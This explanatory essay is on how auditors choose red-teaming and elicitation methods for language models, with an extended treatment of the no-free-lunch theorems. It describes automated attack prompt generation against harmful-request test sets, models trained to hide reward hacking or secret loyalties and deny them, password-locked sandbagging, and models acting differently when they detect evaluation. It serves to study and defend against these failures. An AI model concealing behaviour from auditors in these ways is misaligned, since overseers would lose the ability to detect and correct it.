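# Choosing elicitation and red-teaming methods for unknown model failure modes

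## What the tester knows and does not know when choosing a method

Companies that build large language models test them for harmful behaviour before release, and some also bring in outside auditors. Testers can type hostile questions, run stored lists of prompts, have other language models hold long conversations with the model, or, if they have deeper access, inspect its internals. Each method exposes some failures well and others badly, and the tester usually has to pick one before knowing which failure, if any, the model has.

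Suppose an auditor has two weeks and a fixed budget for staff and computing. A developer gives her a chat model (the target model) and asks whether it does anything harmful that the company has missed. She could hire a dozen experienced testers, pay for several hundred thousand automated queries, or ask for the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) and have a specialist study them. She can afford to do only one of these properly. If the model does have a harmful behaviour (a failure mode), the right choice depends on what triggers it, how common the triggers are, how the model learned it, and whether the model conceals it. She doesn't know any of these facts, which together make up the failure structure.

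### Three overlapping terms

Elicitation means getting a model to show a behaviour or ability that it has but does not show by default. How hard the tester tries greatly affects what she sees. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that if a claim about what a model can do doesn't say how the testers elicited it, the claim is really about one testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain agentic tasks much more than changing the model version did.

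Red teaming means testing a model adversarially to find its failures. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the name from military war games through cybersecurity in its summary of a workshop on AI testing. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the 2023 US executive order on AI, which called red teaming "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

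Alignment auditing is newer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines it as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours, and the auditor starts without a description of those behaviours. The word "audit" can mislead here, because the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with a standard. An alignment auditor has no such standard to check against.

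People use the terms "red teaming" and "elicitation" inconsistently. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats red teaming as the special case of elicitation that aims at harmful behaviour. CSET reports that testers often use "red teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes a lack of consensus on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) repeats an older warning that red teaming "is not an audit", because treating it as one may reduce how much people share about possible vulnerabilities. The auditor in the example does not have to settle these definitions. For each method, she needs to ask whether somebody must write down the failure in advance and what access to the model the method requires.

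### The methods and what each one needs

Human testers need the least access to the model, only a chat window. In the exercises that CSET describes, the organisers may tell the testers what the model is not supposed to do, and the testers then try one strategy after another. People can notice odd behaviour that nobody listed in advance, but they are slow and expensive. The developer's own predictions about the model's effects also shape who is on the team and which scenarios it tries, so the search is likely to miss effects the developer did not predict.

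A fixed prompt set is a stored list of test inputs with a rule for scoring the answers. It takes few resources to run and lets testers compare models on the same inputs, but it can only find failures that somebody has already foreseen. It also becomes outdated quickly. Huang and colleagues looked at a published set of conversations from February 2024 that tests whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Models released within a year scored almost perfectly on it. Methods that adapted their prompts to these newer models still found the failure, but in other conversations.

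To generate prompts with another model, the tester describes the behaviour in words, perhaps with a few examples, and a second language model writes as many test inputs as she can run. Besides this description, she needs a judge, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure, because she can't read a hundred thousand outputs herself. In the basic version, the generator doesn't receive the target model's replies, so every target gets the same kind of prompt. Testers can also train the generator on recorded exchanges with the target, which takes more work but fits the prompts to that model.

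Search towards a specified output goes further and uses the target's replies to improve the next attempt. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, show clearly what this family takes for granted. They train an investigator model, which receives a target behaviour and returns a prompt meant to produce it. The behaviour can be an exact string of text, or it can be a rubric, a criterion in ordinary language that another model checks. For exact strings, training raises this quantity:

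average, over outputs y drawn from P, of log p(y | x)

Here y is the output the tester wants to see, x is the prompt the investigator writes to elicit it, and p(y | x) is the probability that the target model answers x with y. Two further terms reward variety and natural wording. Without the variety term, the investigator tends to settle on a single way of prompting. The tester uses what they already know to choose P, the collection of outputs to aim at, because the formula has no term for finding out what belongs in it.

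With that knowledge, the method works well. Li and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 50 harmful requests from a standard test set, with 25 attempts at each. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the judge rules that the harmful behaviour appeared, and they acknowledge that this judge gives some false positives. Prompts from an investigator trained against that small model also succeeded on 98% of the requests with a larger model of the same family, but on at most 28% with GPT-4o and at most 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models are now old. The tester therefore needs many queries to the actual target or a closely related model.

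The rubric experiments bear more directly on the auditor's problem. One used 3,600 rubrics built from common misconceptions, and the investigators got the target to support the false answer in 85% of them. Another used 3,804 descriptions of disordered behaviour from a psychiatric manual, with a success rate of 81%. An investigator trained only to guess prompts from replies already reached 82% and 76%, so further training added little on these two tasks. An auditor who does not know which strange behaviour to look for can borrow a long catalogue from another field, such as the psychiatric manual, and try every entry. This widens P a good deal, but a behaviour missing from the catalogue stays outside the search, and even a 100% success rate on the listed behaviours would be no evidence about it.

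Multi-turn investigator agents are language models given tools and instructions to audit another model over a whole conversation. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source example, an auditor model simulates a situation, talks to the target, and backs up to try another approach when it gets stuck. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions by default. A researcher supplies "seed instructions", each describing a scenario to explore. According to Anthropic, specific, concrete seeds worked best because the models of the time were good at turning one seed into many variants but poor at inventing a high-level strategy. The agent therefore makes a hypothesis easier to test, but the tester still needs a hypothesis to start with. Anthropic has since passed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs and integrated it with Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth, whereas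 Petri explores a wide range.

Fine-tuning for elicitation means training a copy of the model a little further so that it uses an ability that prompts fail to bring out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested this on models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. A few good demonstrations often recovered the locked ability, even when they came from a restricted domain. When testers had no demonstrations but could judge answers, reinforcement learning (training on a score) also often worked, though somewhat less reliably. The tester needs permission to train the model and must know which ability she is looking for.

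The last family, called white-box methods, reads or steers the model's internals, while black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. The tools that Sheshadri and colleagues compare include sparse autoencoders, which break the model's activations into features that a person can try to label, and steering vectors, which push the activations in a chosen direction, for example towards honesty, so that the tester can see how the answer changes. Several of these tools read the activations on 50 general-purpose investigation prompts, so the tester does not first have to find what triggers the failure. She does need access to the activations and the patience to separate signal from noise.

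### Three kinds of ignorance

Suppose the developer tells the auditor that an earlier version of the model agreed with users whenever they insisted on a falsehood. She then knows the kind of failure but not what triggers it. She can write a rubric for the failure, have a program apply it, and search for conversations that meet it. Whether she finds any depends on how rare the triggering conversations are compared with the number of conversations she can pay for.

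If the developer has nothing to report and the kind of failure is unknown, the auditor cannot write a rubric for it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to have, among other behaviours, a secret geopolitical loyalty and an opposition to AI regulation. These may surface only in particular contexts, so a tester could talk to the model about unrelated topics for two weeks without seeing either. Judging is also harder, because the judge must recognise a harm that nobody described to it. Petri's default judge includes a catch-all category, "misaligned behavior", which Anthropic lists among the hardest to calibrate because reasonable people disagree about what belongs there. Not knowing the kind of failure is probably a bigger problem for search than for human testers, agents with very varied seeds or the reading of internals, because search requires the tester to commit to more in advance.

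In the remaining case, the model conceals the failure. It may deny a behaviour when asked about it but still display it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, yet an investigator agent using only ordinary chat reliably identified behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion, because they showed up in ordinary replies. A behaviour that disappears under test is a worse problem. Models can often tell from artificial details that a conversation is an evaluation, and Anthropic points out that the researcher then no longer sees how the model behaves in general. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic, and the third version can run tests with the system prompt (the standing instructions) and surrounding software of a real deployment. If such measures fail, running more conversations of the same sort helps the auditor very little,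 because the model conceals the behaviour in each of them.

A different kind of access to a model may reveal problems that more conversations with it would not. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used during its training, and also trained it never to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the correct explanation, but the fourth, which had no access to the training data, did not. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from one exercise with four teams, and there may be no small set of documents that explains a real failure. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who suspects concealment should negotiate over access before running queries.

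She may well have no reason to suspect it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a key assumption of model evaluation, that existing auditing techniques can detect misalignment. She cannot check this assumption from inside her own audit, because a well-concealed failure would leave her with the same transcripts as no failure. The three kinds of ignorance can also occur together, and she may not know which of them she has.

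### The choice as a table

Suppose the auditor has three methods, A, B and C, and believes that the failure has one of three structures. Each entry in the table is a detection probability, which is the chance that the method, given one unit of budget, finds a failure of that structure if it is present. All the numbers are invented.

| Method | Structure 1: a rare single prompt triggers the failure | Structure 2: the failure appears only late in a conversation | Structure 3: the model conceals the failure under test | Average, if all three are equally likely |
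|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

For example, A could be search, B an investigator agent and C a method that reads the model's internals, though measured detection rates for real tools follow a much less clear pattern.

The auditor doesn't know which of the three structures she faces, so she gives each a prior probability (one assigned before testing) of one third. Method A then finds the failure with probability (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.3. The result is the same for B and C, so she has no reason to prefer one method over another. If somebody tells her the structure, she can choose the matching method, which finds the failure with probability 0.7. The information raises her chance by 0.4, more than doubling it, without any improvement to the methods.

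Partial information can help too. Suppose a clue, such as an incident with an earlier model, points to the correct structure with probability q, and the auditor always uses the method that fits the structure it points to. Her chance of finding the failure is 0.7q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.6q. A clue that is right half the time gives her a 0.4 chance, and one that is right four times in five gives 0.58. At q = 1/3, following the clue is no better than rolling the die, which gives 0.3. Below that it is worse, and a clue that is right one time in five gives only 0.22. An earlier model's failures are therefore a good guide only if the new model's failures resemble them.

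The three methods tie because the table makes each one strong in one column and equally weak in the others. Adding a method D that finds every structure with probability 0.35 breaks the tie. D is then the best choice for an auditor who knows nothing about the structure, and A becomes better only if she gives structure 1 a probability above about 0.42. Real methods may include one like D, or one that beats another in every column, and she could then choose sensibly without knowing anything about the structure. The no-free-lunch theorems describe a setting in which no such D can exist.

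## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove about comparing search methods

In the auditor's example, D had a better average than the other methods. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that in one idealised kind of search, every method has the same average over all possible problems, weighted equally. They were writing about general-purpose optimisation algorithms, such as hill climbing, which look for the lowest value of a function by sampling it point by point. An auditor who sends prompts to a model one at a time and scores each reply is doing much the same thing, though real language models may not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

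### The theorem, its conditions and its proof

Let X be the set of prompts that the auditor could send, and Y the set of scores that a judge could give. A function f assigns one score to every prompt in X. It is a complete description of how the model behaves on those prompts, which is exactly what she lacks. A search method is a rule that looks at the prompts tried so far, with their scores, and picks the next prompt. After m prompts she has a list d of m scores, in the order in which she saw them. For any two methods a and b, any m and any list d, the first theorem is

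Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b), where both sums run over all functions f from X to Y.

P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a, after m prompts on function f, has produced exactly the list d. If the method involves no randomness, this probability is either 0 or 1, so each side of the equation counts the functions on which the method would produce d, and this count is the same for every method. Any measure of performance calculated from d, such as whether a failure turned up in the first 50 prompts or how bad the worst reply was, therefore has the same average for every method. Wolpert and Macready show that this also holds for methods that choose prompts at random.

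X and Y must be finite, which they always are on a digital computer. The method must not repeat a prompt, or the auditor must not count the repeats. Performance must depend only on the observed scores, so the theorem doesn't cover running time or staff costs, and a method that produces the same list for half the money is better. Every function must have equal weight in the sum.

People object most to the equal weights, since nobody thinks a real model is equally likely to behave in every conceivable way. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) restates the theorem with f as a random function drawn from the uniform distribution, which can make it look like a claim about the world. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, rejects that reading and describes the uniform average as a tool for proving things about other distributions. A result like this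 is what Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls "measure-relative", because it compares expected performance and an expectation requires weighting the possible situations.

To prove the theorem, suppose the auditor has already seen m scores. The functions that remain possible match those scores on the prompts she has tried and can take any values in Y on the others. At any untried prompt, each score in Y occurs in equally many of these functions, because every score there can be combined with every way of filling in the other untried prompts. The next score therefore has the same distribution whichever untried prompt she picks, so the scores she has seen don't help her choose.

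Wolpert and Macready turn this into a proof by induction on m. With |X| prompts and |Y| possible scores, any given score on the first prompt comes from |Y|^(|X| − 1) functions. Each further prompt divides the count by |Y|, so any list of m scores comes from |Y|^(|X| − m) functions, whichever method chose the prompts. The result relies on an odd view of evidence. Even if a thousand nearly identical prompts have all produced a harmful reply, the sum gives as much weight to functions in which the next such prompt produces a harmless reply as to functions in which it produces a harmful one.

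The no-free-lunch theorems also cover functions that change between queries, which might describe a model that its developer keeps updating. Averaged over all one-to-one mappings by which functions could change into one another, search methods again perform equally well from the second query onwards. If the auditor knows how the function changes, one method can outperform another.

### Three prompts, eight functions

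The smallest useful case has three prompts, called left, middle and right. Each prompt either produces the harmful behaviour and fails (F), or passes (P), which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions. One method always tries left and then middle. An adaptive method tries middle first, then left if middle passes or right if it fails.

| Function (left, middle, right) | Fixed order observes | Adaptive order observes |
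|---|---|---|
| P P P | P, P | P, P |
| P P F | P, P | P, P |
| P F P | P, F | F, P |
| P F F | P, F | F, F |
| F P P | F, P | P, F |
| F P F | F, P | P, F |
| F F P | F, F | F, P |
| F F F | F, F | F, F |

Both methods find a failure within two queries in six of the eight functions. Each of the four possible lists also appears exactly twice in each column, as the formula 2^(3 − 2) = 2 requires. With pass-or-fail scores, an adaptive method has received only passes before its first failure, so it has had nothing to adapt to. After a failure, it behaves differently on different functions, but the counts still match.

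The condition on repeats matters even here, because an auditor who sends the left prompt twice finds a failure in only four of the eight functions. In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) studies when methods stop being equal, using the same kind of set-up with pass-or-fail functions, no repeats, and algorithms that differ only in the order they evaluate points in.

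Suppose now that the auditor learns that the middle prompt fails whenever either of its neighbours does, perhaps because it combines features of the other two. This rules out P P F, F P P and F P F and leaves five functions. Starting with the middle prompt finds a failure on the first try in four of them, while starting with either end prompt does so in two.

This is consistent with the theorem, because over all eight functions each starting point finds a failure on the first query four times. In the three functions that the auditor ruled out, starting on the left finds a failure on the first query in two, while starting in the middle never does. She gains because she knows that she can ignore these functions, on which the middle is a bad place to start. Her gain also depends on her budget. With two queries, any pair that includes the middle finds a failure in four of the five remaining functions,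 while trying both ends finds one in three.

### The expected wait for a first failure

Across the full set of eight functions, half the prompts fail on average, but an auditor usually expects failures to be much rarer. Suppose that exactly k of N prompts fail, that every placement of the k failures is equally likely, and that she never repeats a prompt. The expected number of prompts up to and including the first failure is (N + 1)/(k + 1), whatever order she uses. This formula appears in Igel and Toussaint's *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (2004) and follows from a symmetry argument.

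Line up the N prompts in the order in which the method will send them. The k failures divide the N − k passing prompts into k + 1 runs, one before the first failure, one after the last, and one between each neighbouring pair. Some of these runs may be empty. Since every placement is equally likely, no run is longer on average than any other, and each has an expected length of (N − k)/(k + 1). The auditor has to get through the opening run and then send one more prompt, so her expected wait is

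(N − k)/(k + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(k + 1).

With three prompts and one failure, this gives 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. With 100,000 prompts and nine failures, it gives about 10,000. The spread around that average is wide, since the chance of seeing no failure in the first 10,000 prompts is about 39%.

The same nine failures could instead sit next to each other in the list, for instance because the list is sorted by topic and only one narrow topic causes failures. If every position of the block is equally likely, going through the list from the top takes about 50,000 prompts on average to find the first failure. A random order still takes about 10,000. Trying every ninth prompt can't miss the block and takes about 5,556, which makes it nine times as fast as going from the top.

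Wolpert and Macready recommend random search as a benchmark for judging whether an algorithm suits a problem, and the formula provides that benchmark. If a sophisticated method needs 9,000 prompts where a random order would need 10,000, either the method uses very little of the problem's structure or the problem has very little structure to use.

### Which sets of problems produce a tie

The original theorem covers the set of all functions. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley extended it to smaller sets. They proved that when all functions in a set are equally likely, every pair of methods ties on every performance measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if, for every function in it, the set also contains every function made by shuffling that function's scores among the prompts. For example, a closed set that contains the function in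 which only the left prompt fails must also contain the functions in which only the middle prompt fails and only the right prompt fails.

The five functions in the example do not form such a set, because they include P F P but neither F P P nor P P F. The theorem therefore allows one starting point to beat another, as the middle one did.

Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, counted how many sets are closed. With pass-or-fail scores, shuffling can turn a function into any other function with the same number of failures and into nothing else. A closed set must therefore contain either all the functions with a given number of failures or none of them. Three prompts allow four possible numbers of failures, from zero to three, which makes 2^4 − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets. The eight functions form 2^8 − 1 = 255 non-empty sets altogether,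 so about 6% are closed. The general formula for the fraction is

(2^C − 1) / (2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1),

where C is the number of ways to distribute the |X| prompts among the |Y| scores if one only counts how many prompts get each score. The fraction shrinks extremely fast. For eight prompts with pass-or-fail scores it is already around 10^−74.

The rarity of closed sets does not show that the theorem almost never applies, because the count treats every set of functions as equally likely to be the one a tester faces. That assumption is as implausible as the uniform distribution over functions that it replaces. Closed sets are also easy to describe. For example, "Nine of these 100,000 prompts fail, and I have no idea which" defines one, and it fairly describes what an auditor may know at the start.

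Igel and Toussaint consider the possibility that the rare closed sets could be the ones that matter in practice, and respond with a separate, better argument. In most real problems, some points are neighbours and others are not, and neighbouring points tend to have related values. Suppose the best value is never next to the worst in any function in a set. Shuffling the values can put the two side by side, which produces a function outside the set, so the set cannot be closed. Applying this argument to testing requires some notion of which prompts are neighbours and some reason to think that the model behaves similarly on neighbouring prompts.

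Even then, an auditor who learns that a set is not closed knows only that some pair of methods differs on some performance measure, which may not be one she cares about. For example, a set might contain two functions, one in which only the left prompt fails and one in which only the middle and right prompts fail. This set is not closed, yet any first query finds a failure in exactly one of the two functions. A difference appears only at the second query, by which point trying left then middle has found a failure in both functions, while trying middle then right has found failures in only one. Igel and Toussaint write that breaking the condition ensures the possibility of a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch, and that their results do not quantify any differences.

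Their 2004 paper drops the assumption that all functions in the set are equally likely and gives each function f its own prior probability p(f). All methods tie if and only if functions that contain the same scores in a different arrangement always have the same prior probability. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, call such a distribution "block" uniform. For example, the auditor might put 90% on a model with no failures at all and 9% on exactly one failure. Every order would still be as good as any other as long as she spreads each of those probabilities evenly over the possible places. The methods also tie if she believes that each prompt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. To favor one method over another, she needs some belief about where the failures are, in addition to how common they are.

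Igel and Toussaint add that a randomly chosen prior satisfies this condition with probability zero. This offers little reassurance, because the same is true of almost any exact equality, and search methods still perform almost equally well under a prior that nearly satisfies the condition.

### Performance as a match between method and problem

Wolpert and Macready's own explanation of why some algorithms nevertheless work well in practice uses the same ingredients. The probability that method a produces the list d is

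P(d | m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, a) P(f), summed over all functions f.

This is an inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry per function. The entries P(d | f, m, a) describe only the method, and the entries P(f) are the probabilities of the different problems, which don't depend on the method. Performance is high when the two lists have large entries for the same functions, or, in the paper's geometric terms, when the method is "aligned" with the distribution of problems.

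In the three-prompt case, "starting in the middle succeeds at once" corresponds to a list of eight entries, with a 1 for each of the four functions in which the middle prompt fails. The list for starting on the left also has four 1s, but in different places. If P(f) is 1/8 for every function, both products are 4/8. If P(f) is 1/5 for the five remaining functions and 0 for the others, the product is 4/5 for the middle, because all four of its 1s fall on remaining functions, and 2/5 for the left, because only two of its 1s do. Since every starting point has the same number of 1s, one can do better than another only if P(f) gives more probability to the functions where it has 1s.

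Wolpert and Macready apply this to decades of work on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. In their view, researchers gradually built algorithms that fit the kinds of route problems they cared about, without writing down the distribution of those problems. Often nobody can write it down, and deriving the best algorithm from a known distribution is also hard.

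They draw a stricter consequence from the formula, which seems the most useful one for an auditor. The existence of structure in a problem is no reason to prefer a particular method. She has to know what the structure is and use a method that reflects it. If she has heard that an earlier model failed only in long conversations but still runs her usual single-prompt search, that knowledge doesn't improve her search.

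Wolpert also proves that the methods tie when their performance is averaged over all possible distributions P(f) instead of over functions. A method that does well on one group of distributions does correspondingly badly on the rest. So the common reply that real problems are not uniformly distributed is true, but it does not favour any particular method. The theorem does not rule out favouring a method on the basis of a specific P(f) that one can defend, since the average again includes distributions that nobody would take seriously.

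The same issue arises when choosing a method by its track record. Wolpert imagines two scientists choosing from the same set of learning algorithms. One picks the algorithm that did best on held-back data, and the other picks the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible target functions, their choices perform equally well. Wolpert and Macready have a related result for search that holds the function fixed and averages over pairs of algorithms. On that average, continuing with the algorithm that has done better so far works no better than switching to the one that has done worse.

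Wolpert doesn't recommend the perverse strategy. He finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it, and he observes that researchers argue about nearly every assumption in machine learning except the one behind rejecting it. An auditor who picks the method that worked best on last year's models relies on the same assumption. It is probably a good one, but the theorems don't help justify it.

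### Differences that survive the theorem

Methods with equal averages can still differ considerably on individual problems. Consider three fixed orders for testing three prompts, exactly one of which fails. The entries are the number of queries each order needs to find the failing prompt.

| The prompt that fails | Left, middle, right | Middle, right, left | Right, left, middle |
|---|---|---|---|
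| Left | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Right | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the left prompt is the one that fails, the order that starts on the left finds the failure two queries sooner than the order that starts in the middle. In the other two cases, it finds the failure one query later. It is never two queries slower, even on functions with more than one failure. Wolpert and Macready call this a head-to-head minimax distinction, meaning that one method beats the other by some margin on at least one function, and the other never wins by that margin. The averages stay equal because the second method wins more often, but by a smaller margin.

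This test cannot rank the three starting points, so it gives no reason to start on the left, even to an auditor who dreads a large loss more than several small ones. Starting on the left beats starting in the middle, and starting in the middle beats starting on the right, but starting on the right beats starting on the left.

Wolpert and Macready's own example is more artificial, with a scoring rule built for the purpose. In 1997 they did not know how common or how large such asymmetries are, but they proved that two methods show none if the prompts they try do not overlap. In 2020 Wolpert was still speculating that head-to-head differences might one day justify familiar habits, such as choosing the algorithm with the best record.

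In this small example, shuffling the prompts first lowers the worst-case expected wait from three queries to two, but doesn't change the average over the rows. Each of the three orders has a row in which it needs three queries, while an auditor who shuffles expects to need two in every row.

The gap widens with the size of the problem. With nine failures among 100,000 prompts, any fixed order takes 99,992 prompts to reach the first failure if all nine are at the end. A random order takes about 10,000 on average, wherever the failures are. A single shuffle can still be unlucky, so the advantage holds only on average. It may matter most when the failures aren't placed by chance. If a developer has already fixed the failures near the top of a well-known list, a tester who works down that list will find the remaining ones late.

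## Whether the theorems limit the testing of language models

The theorems apply to an auditor's work only if their conditions hold there, and several don't. A violated condition helps her only if it also gives her a reason to prefer one method over another. A model that conceals its failures violates one of the conditions in a way that makes her job harder.

### Costs, randomness, judges and access

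The theorems ignore cost, which can make one method better value than another. Suppose a prompt costs one cent and a long conversation costs a dollar. If failures are rare and a conversation is no more likely than a prompt to expose one, prompts are about 100 times better value. If a tester thinks a conversation is 500 times as likely to expose one, conversations are better value. The choice still depends on what she assumes about where failures appear.

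Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can pass once and fail the next time. Wolpert notes that the theorem extends easily to random functions, so randomness alone changes little, but it does affect the value of repeating a prompt. Suppose one prompt in a hundred is faulty, and a faulty prompt produces the harmful reply half the time. The first query then fails with probability 0.005. If it passes, the same prompt has about a 0.0025 chance of failing on a second try, while a fresh prompt still has a 0.005 chance. An auditor looking for her first failure should therefore switch to a fresh prompt after a pass. If faulty prompts fail only once in a thousand tries, she learns almost nothing from a pass, and repeating the prompt is about as good as switching.

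The theorem also takes the scores as given, but in an audit they come from a judge who makes mistakes. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same reply, the theorem applies to the verdicts. A method that does well may then be good at finding harmful replies, or harmless ones that the judge wrongly flags. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's research lab, argues that a failure rate depends on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling as well as on the model. A stricter judge that flags borderline replies will report more failures. When two papers report different attack success rates for two methods, differences between the judges may explain part of the gap.

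Access to the model's weights or training data is probably the most useful departure from the theorem's setting, in which a method sees only the prompts it has tried and their scores. An auditor who finds thousands of training documents that reward flattery has learned something about the model before sending a single prompt. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts a number on what a look inside could be worth. Suppose the auditor has a probe, a tool that reads the model's internals and reports whether the trigger for a harmful behaviour is active. To estimate the model's risk in real use to within ε, with a probability of error of at most η, it is enough to collect

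m ≥ 18 / (γ²ε²) × ln(12/η) samples,

where γ is the quality of the probe, with 1 for a perfect one. For an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence, a perfect probe needs about 39,500 samples and a probe with γ = 0.5 needs four times as many. The rarity of the trigger in tests does not appear in the formula. However, Srivastava's white-box tester may also draw samples from real use, which the black-box testers in the same paper cannot do, so the advantage does not come from the internals alone. The result is pure theory, and it starts from a probe that somebody has already built for the right behaviour.

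### The case that the theorems hardly matter

AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, gives the usual reply to the theorems, which is that an algorithm only has to work in our universe. Our universe has a great deal of structure, so it doesn't matter if the algorithm does badly in universes made of noise.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) support this reply with mathematics and experiments in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a typical random string has no program much shorter than itself. If every string of a given length is equally likely, the chance of drawing one that a program can shorten by 20 bits or more is at most about 1 in 500,000. A uniform average over all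 problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody could learn anything. Real datasets have much more structure, and Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets far below the length that random labels would need.

Language models also favour simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues built number sequences from small arithmetic expressions and measured the probability that GPT-3, now a very old model, assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially as the sequences became more complex, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced simpler sequences than coin flips would. The researchers conclude that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions of which built-in preferences a model should have.

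If a model's behaviour follows fairly compact rules, its failures are more likely to fall in a recognisable group of prompts, such as those on one topic or those that arrive late in a long conversation, than to be scattered at random. An auditor who has found one failure should therefore try similar prompts, and can start the search from the failures of an earlier model with similar training. The investigator trained by Li and colleagues gives this some support, since its prompts carried over well to a larger model of the same family, though far less well to models from other companies.

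Goldblum and colleagues also answer Wolpert's doubts about choosing by track record. Suppose somebody picks the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 examples. With more than 99% probability, the winner's error rate on new examples will exceed its error rate on those examples by less than 3.4 percentage points. The gap is this small because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. An auditor has far fewer candidates but also far fewer examples. If she picks the best of ten testing methods by their results on 30 known failures, the same kind of bound allows a gap of about 34 points. Even that bound assumes that the unknown failures come from the same source as the known ones.

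The inference from simple patterns to clustered failures is plausible, but Goldblum and colleagues did not test it. They studied supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns to predict labels from examples, and explicitly separated their question from the failure of trained models on adversarial inputs. Auditing also has a different goal from prediction. If one prompt in 100,000 fails, a predictor that always answers "pass" is right about the other 99,999 but misses the one failure an auditor is trying to find.

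### What a preference for simplicity buys in search

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, studied search under a prior that favours simple functions. The prior gives each function f a probability proportional to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f, so each extra bit halves the probability. Running a series of coin flips as a computer program would generate functions with roughly these probabilities. Everitt and colleagues defend the prior as a natural choice for someone who believes only that some unknown program produced the function.

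Under this prior, some methods are better than others once the set of prompts is large enough. The methods tie only if rearranging a function's scores among the prompts doesn't change its probability, which it does here. For example, a function in which only the first prompt on the list fails is more probable than one in which only an arbitrary prompt far down the list fails, because "the first one" has a shorter description than "number 73,914".

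The gain is limited. A preference for simplicity makes many prediction problems manageable, but Everitt and colleagues prove that the expected number of prompts needed to find the best-scoring one still grows in proportion to the size of the search space, whatever the method. Part of the reason is needle-in-a-haystack functions, in which exactly one prompt produces a failure and the replies to the others give no hint of where it is. With 100,000 prompts, specifying the needle's position takes about 17 bits, plus a fixed overhead, whereas an arbitrary pass-or-fail function needs about 100,000 bits. Needle functions are therefore simple, and the prior gives them a fair amount of weight. Yet when every position is equally likely, finding the needle takes about 50,000 prompts on average.

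A second argument in the paper applies to any search method that a computer can run. A short program can simulate the method on every possible function and output one on which the method does as badly as possible. That function therefore has a short description, so a prior that favours short descriptions can't give it a negligible probability.

These results limit how the number of prompts needed grows with the size of the search space, and they imply little about any particular audit. Everitt and colleagues warn that the constants may be tiny, on the order of 2^(−100) for a method that takes 100 bits to describe. A method that needs a thousandth as many prompts as random search would be consistent with the theorem and extremely useful to an auditor. The needle-in-a-haystack case is more worrying for her, because a model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular password is close to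 one. That rule is easy to state and probably easy to train into a model, but replies to all other prompts may give no clue to the password.

### The case that the warning survives

Wolpert replies to Lattimore and Hutter's earlier work on learning that it assumes a prior that favors simplicity and shows that some algorithms do better under that prior, as the theorems would lead one to expect. An auditor may well accept this assumption, but it doesn't tell her whether the simple rule behind her model's failure involves a topic, the length of the conversation or a password, and each of these calls for a different method.

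If she tries to learn this from experience, she has a specific reason to distrust the track record in testing, because the methods being compared helped to produce it. For ordinary problems, hardly anyone would distrust a method with a good track record, even though the theorems don't justify trusting it.

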